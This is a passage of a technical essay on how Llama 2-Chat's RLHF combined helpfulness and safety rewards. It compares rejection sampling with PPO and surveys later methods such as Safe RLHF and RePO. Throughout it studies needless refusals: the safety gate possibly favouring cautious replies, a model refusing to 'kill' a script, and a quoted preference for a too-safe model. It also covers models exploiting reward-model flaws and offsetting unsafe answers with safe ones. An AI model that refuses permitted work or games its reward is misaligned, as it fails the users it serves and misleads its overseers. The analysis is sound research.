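Precision in particular doesn't carry over from one set of prompts to another, because it depends on prevalence, the share of answers that are unsafe. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate (the share of safe answers that the threshold wrongly flags), then

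$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Meta didn't report f, but one can estimate it. Across the safety data, about 44% of answers were unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, 10,000 test answers would include 4,400 unsafe ones, and the threshold would catch 2,420 of them. For a precision of 0.89, it must also flag about 299 of the 5,600 safe answers, a false-positive rate of 5.3%. Holding that rate and the recall fixed gives the following results for other sets of 10,000 answers:

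| Share of answers that are unsafe | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2,420 | 299 | 89% |
| 10% | 550 | 481 | 53% |
| 1% | 55 | 529 | 9% |

If 1% of answers were unsafe, more than nine out of ten flagged answers would be false alarms. Most of the cases where the threshold overrode the helpfulness score would therefore be mistakes, and the policy would learn from them.

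The false-positive rate on ordinary prompts may well be much lower than 5.3%, though. Safe answers in the safety test set respond to requests about crime, self-harm or medical advice, and often mention the danger to warn against it, so they are harder to tell from unsafe answers than an explanation of why bread rises would be. If only 0.5% of safe answers to ordinary prompts scored below 0.15, precision at 1% prevalence would be 53% instead of 9%.

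The five cheerful acceptances among the pizza answers had safety scores between 0.44 and 0.74, all clear of the threshold but not especially high for such harmless replies. Only 10% of the safety model's training mixture was helpfulness data, so it was trained on relatively little everyday conversation. Five scores are only a small hint of how the model rated harmless answers. Scoring a large sample would have settled the question, and Meta had plenty of such answers in its helpfulness data.

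### Did the gate favour cautious replies?

When a prompt is tagged, only the safety model scores the answer, including its usefulness. But that model's rankings matched annotators' on only about 57% of pairs of safe answers. Once a policy has learned to avoid unsafe answers to tagged prompts, most of the remaining differences in reward are between safe answers.

Random errors alone would add noise to the training signal without biasing it. Caution would grow only if the safety model tended to score a refusal above a safe answer that also helps. The roast and dessert scores are consistent with this tendency. Using raw scores would then strengthen it, since a refusal at 0.99 has a raw score 1.65 higher than a fuller answer at 0.95.

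The effect could also spread beyond tagged prompts. The tag affects the reward, but the policy sees only the prompt, so it has to learn from the wording when a cautious answer gets a higher reward. If prompts about bombs are mostly tagged, it may learn to refuse requests that contain the word "bomb", including one for a "bomb drink" for a party. Enough untagged prompts with alarming words would counteract this, because needless refusals to them would get low helpfulness scores.

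There are several reasons to doubt that the effect was large:

- Meta's safety guidelines favoured informative answers over bare refusals, and some of that preference should have reached the safety model.
- The helpfulness data in the safety model's mixture, which helped it rank pairs of safe answers, should have reduced any preference for empty refusals.
- Helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts held up when Meta added adversarial prompts to RLHF.

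The last of these is weaker than it looks, because Meta measured helpfulness on prompts where the gate would normally use the helpfulness score. A test for excess caution would need to use tagged prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them.

The KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its original answers, would also have limited the change, but only weakly at Meta's settings. Suppose the starting policy gives answers B and C equally often on a tagged prompt. With the whitened rewards from the four-answer example, always giving B would raise the average reward by 0.40. The divergence would be log 2, or 0.69, so the penalty would be only 0.007 with the larger β and 0.003 with the smaller one. Even if the policy came to give only an answer that had started with a probability of one in a million, the penalty would be just 0.14 with the larger β. The short training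 runs, the clipped updates and Meta's use of held-out prompts to decide when to stop probably did more to limit the change.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far", and that the model then declines requests or adds too many safety details. *XSTest* (2023), an outside test suite, also found substantial "exaggerated safety" in Llama 2's responses to harmless prompts. Neither observation shows how much the gate contributed, because Llama 2-Chat also learned from human-written refusals and from context distillation, and Meta found that distillation on harmless prompts could cause more false refusals.

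Later work has scored needless refusal directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a general reward model's score with a judge's rating of how far an answer refuses, and applies this reward to harmless prompts. This still depends on correct labels, much as Meta's gate did, because the harmless prompts must be identified.

### What Meta left out

The paper's biggest omission is that it doesn't explain how Meta tagged its prompts. Annotators labelled prompts by risk category during collection, so the tag could have marked every prompt from the safety programme, including those written to provoke the model that turned out harmless. Meta could instead have used a classifier or a list of sensitive words, which might have missed carefully worded requests and flagged harmless ones, such as the dessert request. The paper also doesn't give an error rate for the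 tags or explain whether a tag applied to a whole conversation or only to its latest message.

It also doesn't give the share of PPO prompts that were tagged. In the safety-data experiment, safety examples made up about a tenth of the full mixture. If the PPO prompts followed the same proportions and Meta tagged only the safety ones, a batch of 512 would contain about 51 tagged prompts. The incentives on tagged prompts would then affect about a tenth of the training signal, before accounting for any difference in the spread of the two scores.

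Meta did not publish a count of how often untagged answers scored below 0.15, or any comparison of the gate with one using another threshold, one without tags, or a sum of the two scores. That count would have been easy to produce and would show whether the threshold had much effect beyond that of the tags.

The paper presents the gate as part of the PPO objective, and Meta used PPO only late in the process. The paper describes choosing answers for rejection sampling with the "best reward model accessible at the time", but doesn't explain how Meta combined helpfulness and safety. If Meta used the same gate there, the logit and whitening would have made no difference, because they don't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. The tag and the threshold would still have decided which answer the model learned from.

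## What did rejection sampling and PPO each do, and did the model improve?

Meta trained the first four RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat with rejection sampling fine-tuning alone. It added PPO for the fifth, starting from a checkpoint already fine-tuned with rejection sampling. Touvron and colleagues describe the safety gate only for PPO and don't explain how they combined the helpfulness and safety scores for rejection sampling, so the progress up to V4 isn't evidence that the gate worked.

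| Version | Training method | Where the training answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Rejection sampling | The preceding model |
| V3 | Rejection sampling | V2 only |
| V4 | Rejection sampling | The best answers from all earlier versions |
| V5 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | The best answers from all earlier versions, then new answers during PPO |

### Choosing the best of many answers

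In each round, Meta sampled K answers to every prompt from its most recent 70B model and fine-tuned on the top-scoring ones as if annotators had written them. A reader of Sebastian Raschka's machine learning magazine, who had corresponded with the Llama 2 authors, confirmed that Meta generated all the samples before ranking them and fine-tuning.

Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median rewards among 1 to 100 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, the highest reward rose while the median stayed flat. They interpreted the gap between the two as the potential gain from rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best answer. They didn't publish K, the number of answers they sampled per prompt in training.

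If rewards follow a bell curve, one can work out how the gap grows. One can also work out how far a round of selection moves the policy. Rejection sampling has no KL penalty, but K itself sets a limit. An answer that scores higher than a share u of the policy's answers becomes K·uᴷ⁻¹ times as likely after selection, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

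| Answers per prompt (K) | Best answer's expected lead over the median, in standard deviations | KL divergence after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |

The first ten answers bring more than the next ninety. Even with 100 answers per prompt, one round moves the policy only a modest distance, which helps explain why the method has a reputation for stability. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes it as a stable alternative or precursor to PPO. It also claims that with enough samples the selected answers approach the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which is

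$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Rejection sampling can match the formula for the KL-penalised optimum if it picks among the samples at random, with weights proportional to the exponential of the reward. Meta instead always kept the top-scoring answer. As the number of samples, K, grows, Meta's rule converges on the answer that the reward model scores highest, which is the optimum only when there is no KL penalty. The comparison is still useful at a moderate K, because both the formula and Meta's rule shift probability towards answers that the starting policy already gives and the reward model scores highly.

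Sampling more answers also creates more chances to pick one that the reward model overrates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares rejection sampling with an ordinary reward model and with a "pessimistic" one, which has been through adversarial training. The task used the IMDB dataset of film reviews, and the figures are win rates against human responses:

| Reward model | 16 answers | 32 answers | 64 answers | 128 answers |
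|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

With the ordinary reward model, sampling eight times as many answers raised the win rate by 5.8 points. Switching to the pessimistic model raised it by 9.8 points at 16 answers. The quality of the reward model mattered more here than the number of answers, though film reviews are a much narrower task than chat. The ordinary model's win rate never fell as the number of answers grew, so overrated answers don't seem to have dominated the selection even at 128.

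### The best temperature moved

The variety of the candidate answers matters as much as their number, and it depends on the sampling temperature. A higher temperature produces more varied answers but also more bad ones. Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest reward at several temperatures for a supervised model and for an RLHF model. The best temperature changed during training. For the RLHF model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers.

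This makes sense if RLHF concentrates the model's probabilities. Suppose a supervised model gives one of two words a 90% chance, and RLHF raises that to 94%. Temperature divides the logits, so sampling the second model at a temperature of 1.25 instead of 1 brings the word back to 90% and restores the earlier variety. A developer who kept the old temperature would get K answers that resembled each other more each round, and would gain less from choosing among them. Meta concluded that with a limited computing budget it had to readjust the temperature progressively.

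However, no single temperature suits every prompt. Meta took 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, sampled 25 answers to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the answers overlapped. After RLHF, creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, still drew varied answers as the temperature rose, but factual prompts, such as a question about a capital city, increasingly drew the same answer at any temperature. This consistency is useful if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, rejection sampling has no better answer to choose, even from a hundred nearly identical samples.

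### What V3 forgot

Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers sampled from the version before it. V3 improved overall but got worse at some things. For example, Touvron and colleagues noticed that it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems.

The Llama 2 paper leaves the cause of the decline in rhyming to future research, but the training procedure suggests one. The paper mentions that each new RLHF version started again from the base model. V3 therefore had to learn poetry from V2's selected poems, without inheriting V1's weights. If the reward model's scores barely depended on whether lines rhymed, selection would not have protected the skill, and each version could have lost a little more of it by learning imperfectly from the one before.

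Meta responded by adding the top-scoring answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues reported considerable improvement and said this dealt with the problem. They gave no figures, and they had found the original problem by reading outputs rather than measuring it. It is unclear whether Meta rescored the old answers with its newer reward models before adding them. If it didn't, answers that V1's reward model scored highly could carry that model's mistakes into V4.

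The rhyming problem is still one of the more useful findings in the paper, because it occurred while Meta's overall scores were rising. A reward averaged over many prompts can rise while a skill that few of the prompts test gets worse.

V3 also stopped following earlier instructions as a conversation went on. Early RLHF models told at the start to act as a certain person dropped the role after a few turns. Meta fixed this with a technique it called Ghost Attention. It attached the instruction to every user message, sampled answers from the latest RLHF model, then removed the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned on the result. In a human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention still referred to the instruction in every case at turn 2, in 10% of cases at turn 4 and never at turn 6. The model with it did so in every case up to turn 20. Meta applied Ghost Attention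 after V3, so the choice of algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference between V3 and the later versions.

### Smaller models learned from the largest

Meta ran rejection sampling only with the 70B model, then fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of its answers. This avoided a lot of sampling and gave the smaller models better examples than they could have generated themselves. In a human comparison, the 7B model beat MPT-7B-chat, an open model of the same size, on 60% of prompts.

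A 7B model trained to imitate a 70B model's answers may lack some of the information behind them. If the 70B model correctly gives an obscure date of birth, the 7B model may learn to confidently state dates it hasn't learned. Meta tried to avoid a similar mismatch between its reward models and its chat model, but it left the effects of this distillation for future work.

### How PPO differed

Touvron and colleagues contrast the two algorithms by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it generates K answers to a prompt, while PPO generates only one. PPO has more depth because it updates the policy after each batch of answers and uses the updated policy to generate the next batch, whereas rejection sampling draws a whole round of answers from the same fixed policy.

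An invented example shows why depth matters and why repeated rounds partly make up for its absence. Suppose the policy gives a good answer 20% of the time and a poor one otherwise, and the reward model scores good answers higher. With four samples per prompt, the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected answers perfectly, the new policy would give a good answer 59% of the time, and a second round would raise that to 97%. A single round would need about 16 samples per prompt to match this. Meta similarly noted that its iterative updates made the differences between the two algorithms less pronounced.

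PPO changes the model in smaller steps. Its clip threshold of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise an answer's probability by more than a fifth in one iteration. If the good answer were a single token, its probability could rise from 20% to 24%, then to 29%, and reach about 60% after six iterations. Meta's low learning rate probably made the real steps even smaller.

The algorithms also treat poor answers differently. Rejection sampling discards them and trains the policy only to imitate the best answers. PPO also uses poor answers, making an answer less likely when it scores below expectation. This could matter for safety, because a rare unsafe answer may never be the best of K, and rejection sampling would then make it rarer only indirectly, by training on better answers.

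| PPO setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers per iteration | 512 |
| Answers per gradient step | 64 |
| Clip threshold | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, constant |
| KL weight β | 0.01 for 7B and 13B; 0.005 for 34B and 70B |
| Iterations | 200 to 400 |
| Time per iteration for the 70B model | About 330 seconds |

Meta took one gradient step on each group of 64 answers, so an iteration had eight steps and a full run had 1,600 to 3,200 steps. The learning rate was a twentieth of the starting rate for supervised fine-tuning. At 330 seconds per iteration, a run of the 70B model took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

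Meta split the weights of large models across machines to fit them into memory. This works well when the model processes a whole answer at once, as in a training step. Generating an answer needs a separate pass for every token, and it ran about 20 times slower with the split weights. To avoid this slowdown, Meta gathered a full copy of the weights on each node before generation and freed the memory afterwards.

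A PPO run samples 102,400 to 204,800 answers, enough for rejection sampling on about 10,000 to 20,000 prompts with ten answers each. PPO spreads those answers over far more prompts, or returns to the same prompts repeatedly, but it never ranks several answers to one prompt against each other.

### Who judged the improvement

Many of the people on the project had started out preferring supervised annotation, because reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. By the end, Touvron and colleagues called it highly effective. How well their results support this depends largely on who did the judging. The main comparisons were with ChatGPT, in its March 2023 version of GPT-3.5:

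| Judge | Model | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's two reward models | V3 | Above 50% on both helpfulness and safety |
| GPT-4 | The latest version | Above 60% |
| Human raters, same system prompt for both models | Final 70B | 36% wins, 31.5% ties |
| Human raters, no system prompt for ChatGPT | Final 70B | 44% wins |

The reward models are the least independent judges, since Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat, but not ChatGPT, to score well on them. Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers would then score about 3.5 above average, but only about 1.8 of that would be true quality, and the rest would be error. If the error comes from something Llama 2-Chat can learn, such as a tone that the reward model overrates, the inflated scores will carry over to new prompts.

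Meta knew that Llama 2-Chat might learn to exploit flaws in its reward models, and quoted Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. To check for this, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on open-source preference datasets. If Llama 2-Chat had been exploiting flaws in Meta's own reward models, the two sets of scores should have diverged. Meta saw no divergence, and suggested that regular updates to its reward models may have prevented it.

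This check is sensible but weak. Meta had also trained its own reward models on some open-source preference data, so the general reward model may have shared some of their errors. If they all overrated long answers, for instance, their scores would rise together. Meta published neither the general model's scores nor a list of its training datasets.

GPT-4 is a better judge here than Meta's own reward models because Meta didn't train Llama 2-Chat against it. Meta used 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, and randomly swapped the order of the two answers. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller than with Meta's reward models, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. On 584 prompts, the standard error of a 60% win rate is about two points, so chance doesn't explain the lead, though a systematic preference for one style of answer could. GPT-4 had also agreed with Meta's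 annotators on fewer than 59% of their preference pairs.

The human comparison used 1,917 single-turn and 2,256 multi-turn prompts. Three raters judged each pair of answers, and the better answer was the one that was more helpful while also being safe and honest. The 70B model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Leaving out ties, it won 52.6%, noticeably less than when GPT-4 was the judge. If each prompt counts as one independent result, the lead of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 1.3. The lead is probably real on these prompts, but it doesn't support a claim much stronger than Meta's own, that the model is "competitive with ChatGPT".

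Removing ChatGPT's system prompt affected the results more than the difference between the models did. Meta had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, which asks for helpful, respectful, honest and safe answers. Without it, Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT rose to 44% overall, and from 36% to almost 49% on single-turn prompts. Llama 2-Chat may not have been at its best in either condition. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders at Meta, said that the model is better without its system prompt, which had contributed to needless refusals.

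The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement on Gwet's AC2, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the helpfulness comparisons, and was towards the lower end when the models were closely matched, as with ChatGPT. On some factual questions, both models answered correctly and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. Meta says the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, although one of its sample prompts is an arithmetic problem.

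Comparing the final model with ChatGPT can't show whether V4 was better than V3. Meta published no win rates between versions, so the main evidence of progress from one version to the next is the curves from the reward models and GPT-4.

Red-teaming gives some further evidence of improvement, and it is a tougher test than a fixed set of prompts because testers actively try to make the model fail. For the 7B model, the number of prompts each tester could create per hour that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. But Meta fed the results of each exercise back into training and used other safety measures besides RLHF, so the decline shows that the whole process made the model harder to break, not which part was responsible.

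Results also varied by model size. In Meta's human evaluation, the 34B model's rate of safety violations looked similar to Falcon's, an open model whose answers were usually only a sentence or two long, but its average rating, which also accounted for helpfulness, was much higher. Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that the 34B model's poor safety result was one of the main reasons for holding back its release. He didn't know whether the cause was an error in the evaluation or in the fine-tuning, because the team hadn't had time to find out.

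### Did more safety training cost helpfulness?

In the first of two experiments, Meta compared two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The checkpoint trained with them had higher safety scores and fewer very low ones, while the distribution of helpfulness scores stayed about the same.

The second experiment used six different amounts of safety data, and the mean helpfulness score also stayed constant. Meta described it as varying the data in the RLHF stage, but trained the six variants with its supervised recipe, fine-tuning the pretrained model for two epochs. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the data and provides little evidence about PPO or the gate. Meta's own reward models again scored the results in both experiments.

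Meta also directly measured false refusals, which it defined as refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. It trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the helpfulness test set and on 210 borderline prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. On both sets, the false refusal rate rose as Meta added safety data. With all the safety data, the rate on the helpfulness set was still only about 0.05%, or around seven refusals if that set had about 14,000 prompts. The rate was much higher on the borderline prompts, though a single refusal there would already be about 0.5%.

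Scialom recalled, however, that after the release users mainly complained that the model was too safe and weak at code. For example, when a user wanted to "kill" a running script, the model replied that killing is wrong. Programmers often use such phrases, but annotators' helpfulness prompts may contain few of them. A rate of 0.05% on those prompts can therefore be accurate and still understate the problem for some users. Scialom defended the result, saying he would rather start with a model that was too safe and relax it later than do the opposite.

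### What did PPO add?

Touvron and colleagues do not say in the text how much PPO improved V5. They applied PPO to a finished rejection-sampling checkpoint, so comparing the models from just before and just after PPO would measure what it added at that point. This comparison would not show whether PPO was better than rejection sampling, because another round of rejection sampling with the same amount of compute might have added as much.

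Later research has compared rejection sampling and PPO more directly, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of rejection sampling called RAFT, which trains only on positively rewarded samples. On complex reasoning tasks, it was competitive with PPO and with GRPO, a newer algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, with no standard implementation and no settled explanation of why it works so well.

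Their ablations also suggest that GRPO's advantage came mainly from discarding prompts for which every answer was wrong, and hardly at all from how it normalises rewards. They then proposed Reinforce-Rej, a simple policy-gradient method that discards prompts whose answers are all wrong or all right, and found that it was more stable and gained more per unit of KL divergence.

The reasoning results support Meta's heavy use of rejection sampling, but the method may be weaker in chat than those results suggest. A checker can reject every answer to a maths problem, whereas Meta's procedure, as described, always treated the highest-scoring answer as the new gold standard, even if every candidate was poor. The reward model ranked the answers but had no way to mark them all as wrong. Meta could have dropped prompts whose best answer scored below some cutoff, but pairwise training doesn't guarantee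 that scores are comparable across prompts.

A learned reward can also be hacked, whereas a correct proof stays correct however hard the policy searches for it. PPO can keep changing the policy for hundreds of iterations, so it has more chance to both improve on the starting policy and exploit the reward model. One round of rejection sampling can change the policy only so far, and that limit is more valuable when the reward is unreliable. Comparisons on reasoning tasks largely leave out this advantage.

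*PhysProver* (2026), on proving physics theorems, tests the same order of training that Meta used. The researchers fine-tuned a model with rejection sampling, then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using the same prompts for both stages. After 30 steps of GRPO, overall accuracy was unchanged at 35.6%. Accuracy rose on particle and string theory and fell on relativity, and the researchers attributed the best intermediate result to noise. They concluded that reinforcement learning after rejection sampling may not reliably help when both stages use the same prompts, and noted that developers typically use different ones.

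Thirty steps on one specialised task are weak evidence about Llama 2-Chat, whose PPO runs had at least 200 iterations. But the result suggests that the choice of prompts matters more than it appears to in Meta's account. Meta drew its PPO prompts from its own dataset and didn't specify whether rejection sampling had already used them. If it had, the policy would already have learned its best answers to those prompts before PPO began, and fresh prompts might have left more room for improvement.

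## Do other ways of combining helpfulness and safety work better?

Several methods published since Llama 2 do better than a weighted sum of the two scores, but nobody knows whether they do better than Meta's safety gate. None of the teams behind the main methods tested theirs against the gate with the same reward models and data. Beating a weighted sum doesn't show that a method would also beat the gate, because the gate and a weighted sum can favour different answers to the same prompt.

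### The same four answers under other rules

The four answers from the gate example show how the ways of combining the scores differ. A is the helpful explanation of a scam, B is a refusal, C is careful and fairly useful, and D is nearly the same as A but slightly less safe. The threshold rule in this table gives an answer its helpfulness score if its safety score reaches a limit, and zero otherwise.

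| Answer | R_s | R_h | Equal-weight sum | Product | Threshold of 0.15 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.206 | 0.98 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.190 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | **1.60** | **0.640** | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| D | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.137 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks first under both the sum and the product. Under Meta's gate, B ranks first if the prompt is tagged and A if it isn't. Under a threshold rule, A ranks first at a threshold of 0.15 and C at 0.5. The threshold therefore needs tuning, because it determines which kind of answer the policy learns to give.

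Adding the two scores requires choosing how much weight to give each. On the 0-to-1 scale, C ranks first as long as safety gets between 23% and 80% of the total weight, so the choice doesn't have to be precise. But many developers add the raw scores, before the sigmoid, and then C ranks first only if safety gets between 48% and 64%. With less weight on safety, the policy would learn to give answers like A, and with more, refusals like B. A weight that suits one pair of reward models may not suit another, because the spread of raw scores can differ between pairs.

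Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores avoids having to choose a weight, but the result depends on where zero falls on each scale. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score could change how the product ranks responses, though it wouldn't change their ranking under a sum. Pairwise training doesn't determine that constant, so a product needs scores with a meaningful zero.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

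Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, starts from a limit on harm instead of a fixed weight. It trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmlessness comparisons. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. To put the boundary at zero, the cost model's loss combines comparisons with safety labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

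Here y₁ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The last two terms have the same purpose as Meta's extra safety loss.

Dai and colleagues would ideally have required every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They considered that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

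$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The number d sets how strict the limit is. A multiplier, λ, sets how strongly the policy's training penalises cost. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and once the average is below it, λ falls:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and d was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. An average of −1, for example, would be on the safe side of zero but 2 above the limit. The first update would then raise ln λ from 0 to 0.08, and λ to 1.083. Because the policy's update divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, the cost's share of the weight would rise from 50% to 52%. After five such updates, λ would be 1.62 and the share 62%. If the average cost were −5 instead, the first update would lower λ to 0.923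 and the share to 48%, leaving more weight for helpfulness.

Three rounds of this training, starting from Alpaca-7B, reduced the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to crowdworkers. The model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human comparisons, and by 245 and 268 in GPT-4's comparisons. But each round also used new preference data, and the last two added prompts from red-teaming, so these results don't isolate the multiplier's contribution.

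Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC, where R scores helpfulness and C scores harm, with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. They had GPT-4 compare the results with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight during training, on the two aims together. This is decent evidence that an adjustable weight works better than a constant one, though it comes from one small model, one round of training and one automated judge.

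They also tried using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, much as DeepMind had done with Sparrow's rule model. This improved harmlessness far less than the full cost model, which learned from both comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. The result supports Meta's choice to train its safety model on both.

Llama 2's gate has a threshold and a tag that someone has to set, but it has no weights. Dai and colleagues are therefore not quite right to group Llama 2 with methods that need manual adjustment of the weights between rewards and costs, and the seven fixed-weight runs don't represent the gate. Safe RLHF also needed manual tuning. Between the first and second rounds, its developers tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 and quadrupled α. They gained a setting that is easier to interpret, because a limit on average cost is more informative about the intended behaviour than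 a weight is.

### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

A model can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give some unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of a model that answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, though the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". A policy can make up for harmful answers by being extremely cautious elsewhere, which is bad for both helpfulness and safety.

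Their fix, RePO, replaces each cost with max(C, 0) before averaging. In the example, the very safe answer now counts as 0 instead of −10, so the average is 2.5 and the penalty continues to apply. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda \max(C,0)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. For safe answers, it optimizes only for helpfulness. For unsafe ones, it weighs helpfulness against cost, with λ setting the balance. λ never falls, and it grows whenever the batch contains unsafe answers, up to a cap that the developer chooses.

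RePO's rule is quite close to the half of Meta's gate that applies to untagged prompts. Both rules apply to individual answers and optimise helpfulness alone if the answer is safe enough. As λ grows, RePO's update for an unsafe answer approaches one based on cost alone, just as the gate uses only the safety score for an answer below its threshold. The main difference is the threshold. If the safety score is the sigmoid of the negative cost, RePO's threshold of zero cost corresponds to a safety score of 0.5, while Meta's threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a cost of 1.73. Answer A would therefore count as unsafe under RePO and safe under the gate.

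RePO also estimates expected reward and expected cost separately and compares each answer's score with the matching estimate, whereas the gate puts both kinds of score on one scale.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies Direct Preference Optimization to helpfulness and safety one after the other. "Safe" in the fourth column means a cost of zero or less.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness reward |
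|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
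| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show the loophole. The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.50, far below any limit the method's developers had set, yet more than 9% of its answers were still unsafe by the same cost model. RePO reduced that share to about 4% without making the model less helpful.

The cost-model figures make RePO look somewhat better than it is, because it trained against the same reward and cost models that then scored it. GPT-4, a more independent judge, also found RePO safest but considered only 72% of its answers safe. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the cost model's, since GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the baselines' published models instead of training their own, so the Llama 3.2-3B runs are the fairer comparison. The results above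 also don't show how often the models refused needlessly, which matters because RePO's penalty can only grow.

A researcher could test Meta's rule directly in this setting. The reward and cost models are public, and Dai and colleagues had already sorted their prompts into safety-related and unrelated ones, so those labels could replace Meta's tag. The researcher could train another policy using Meta's rule, with the threshold set at a cost of 1.73, and compare it with RePO and Safe RLHF on the same prompts. This would isolate the effect of the rule, although the model size and data would still differ from Meta's original setup.

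### Transforming the scores before adding them

The trouble with adding raw scores is that a very high score on one aim can make up for a poor one on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a paper from Google and the University of Chicago, propose a sum in which it can't. They first subtract from each score the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then apply a sigmoid and a logarithm, and only then add:

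$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The formula follows from the goal of producing answers that are good on both helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counts as "good" on one aim if a judge would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that preference is the sigmoid of the difference between the two answers' scores. If the judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The combined reward u is the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy weights each answer's starting probability by eᵘ, the probability that the answer is good on both aims.

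In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two aims, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. A plain sum of raw scores rates both answers equally, at 4.39. The transformed sum gives the first answer a joint probability of 0.81 and the second 0.45, and training would raise the first answer's probability relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.8.

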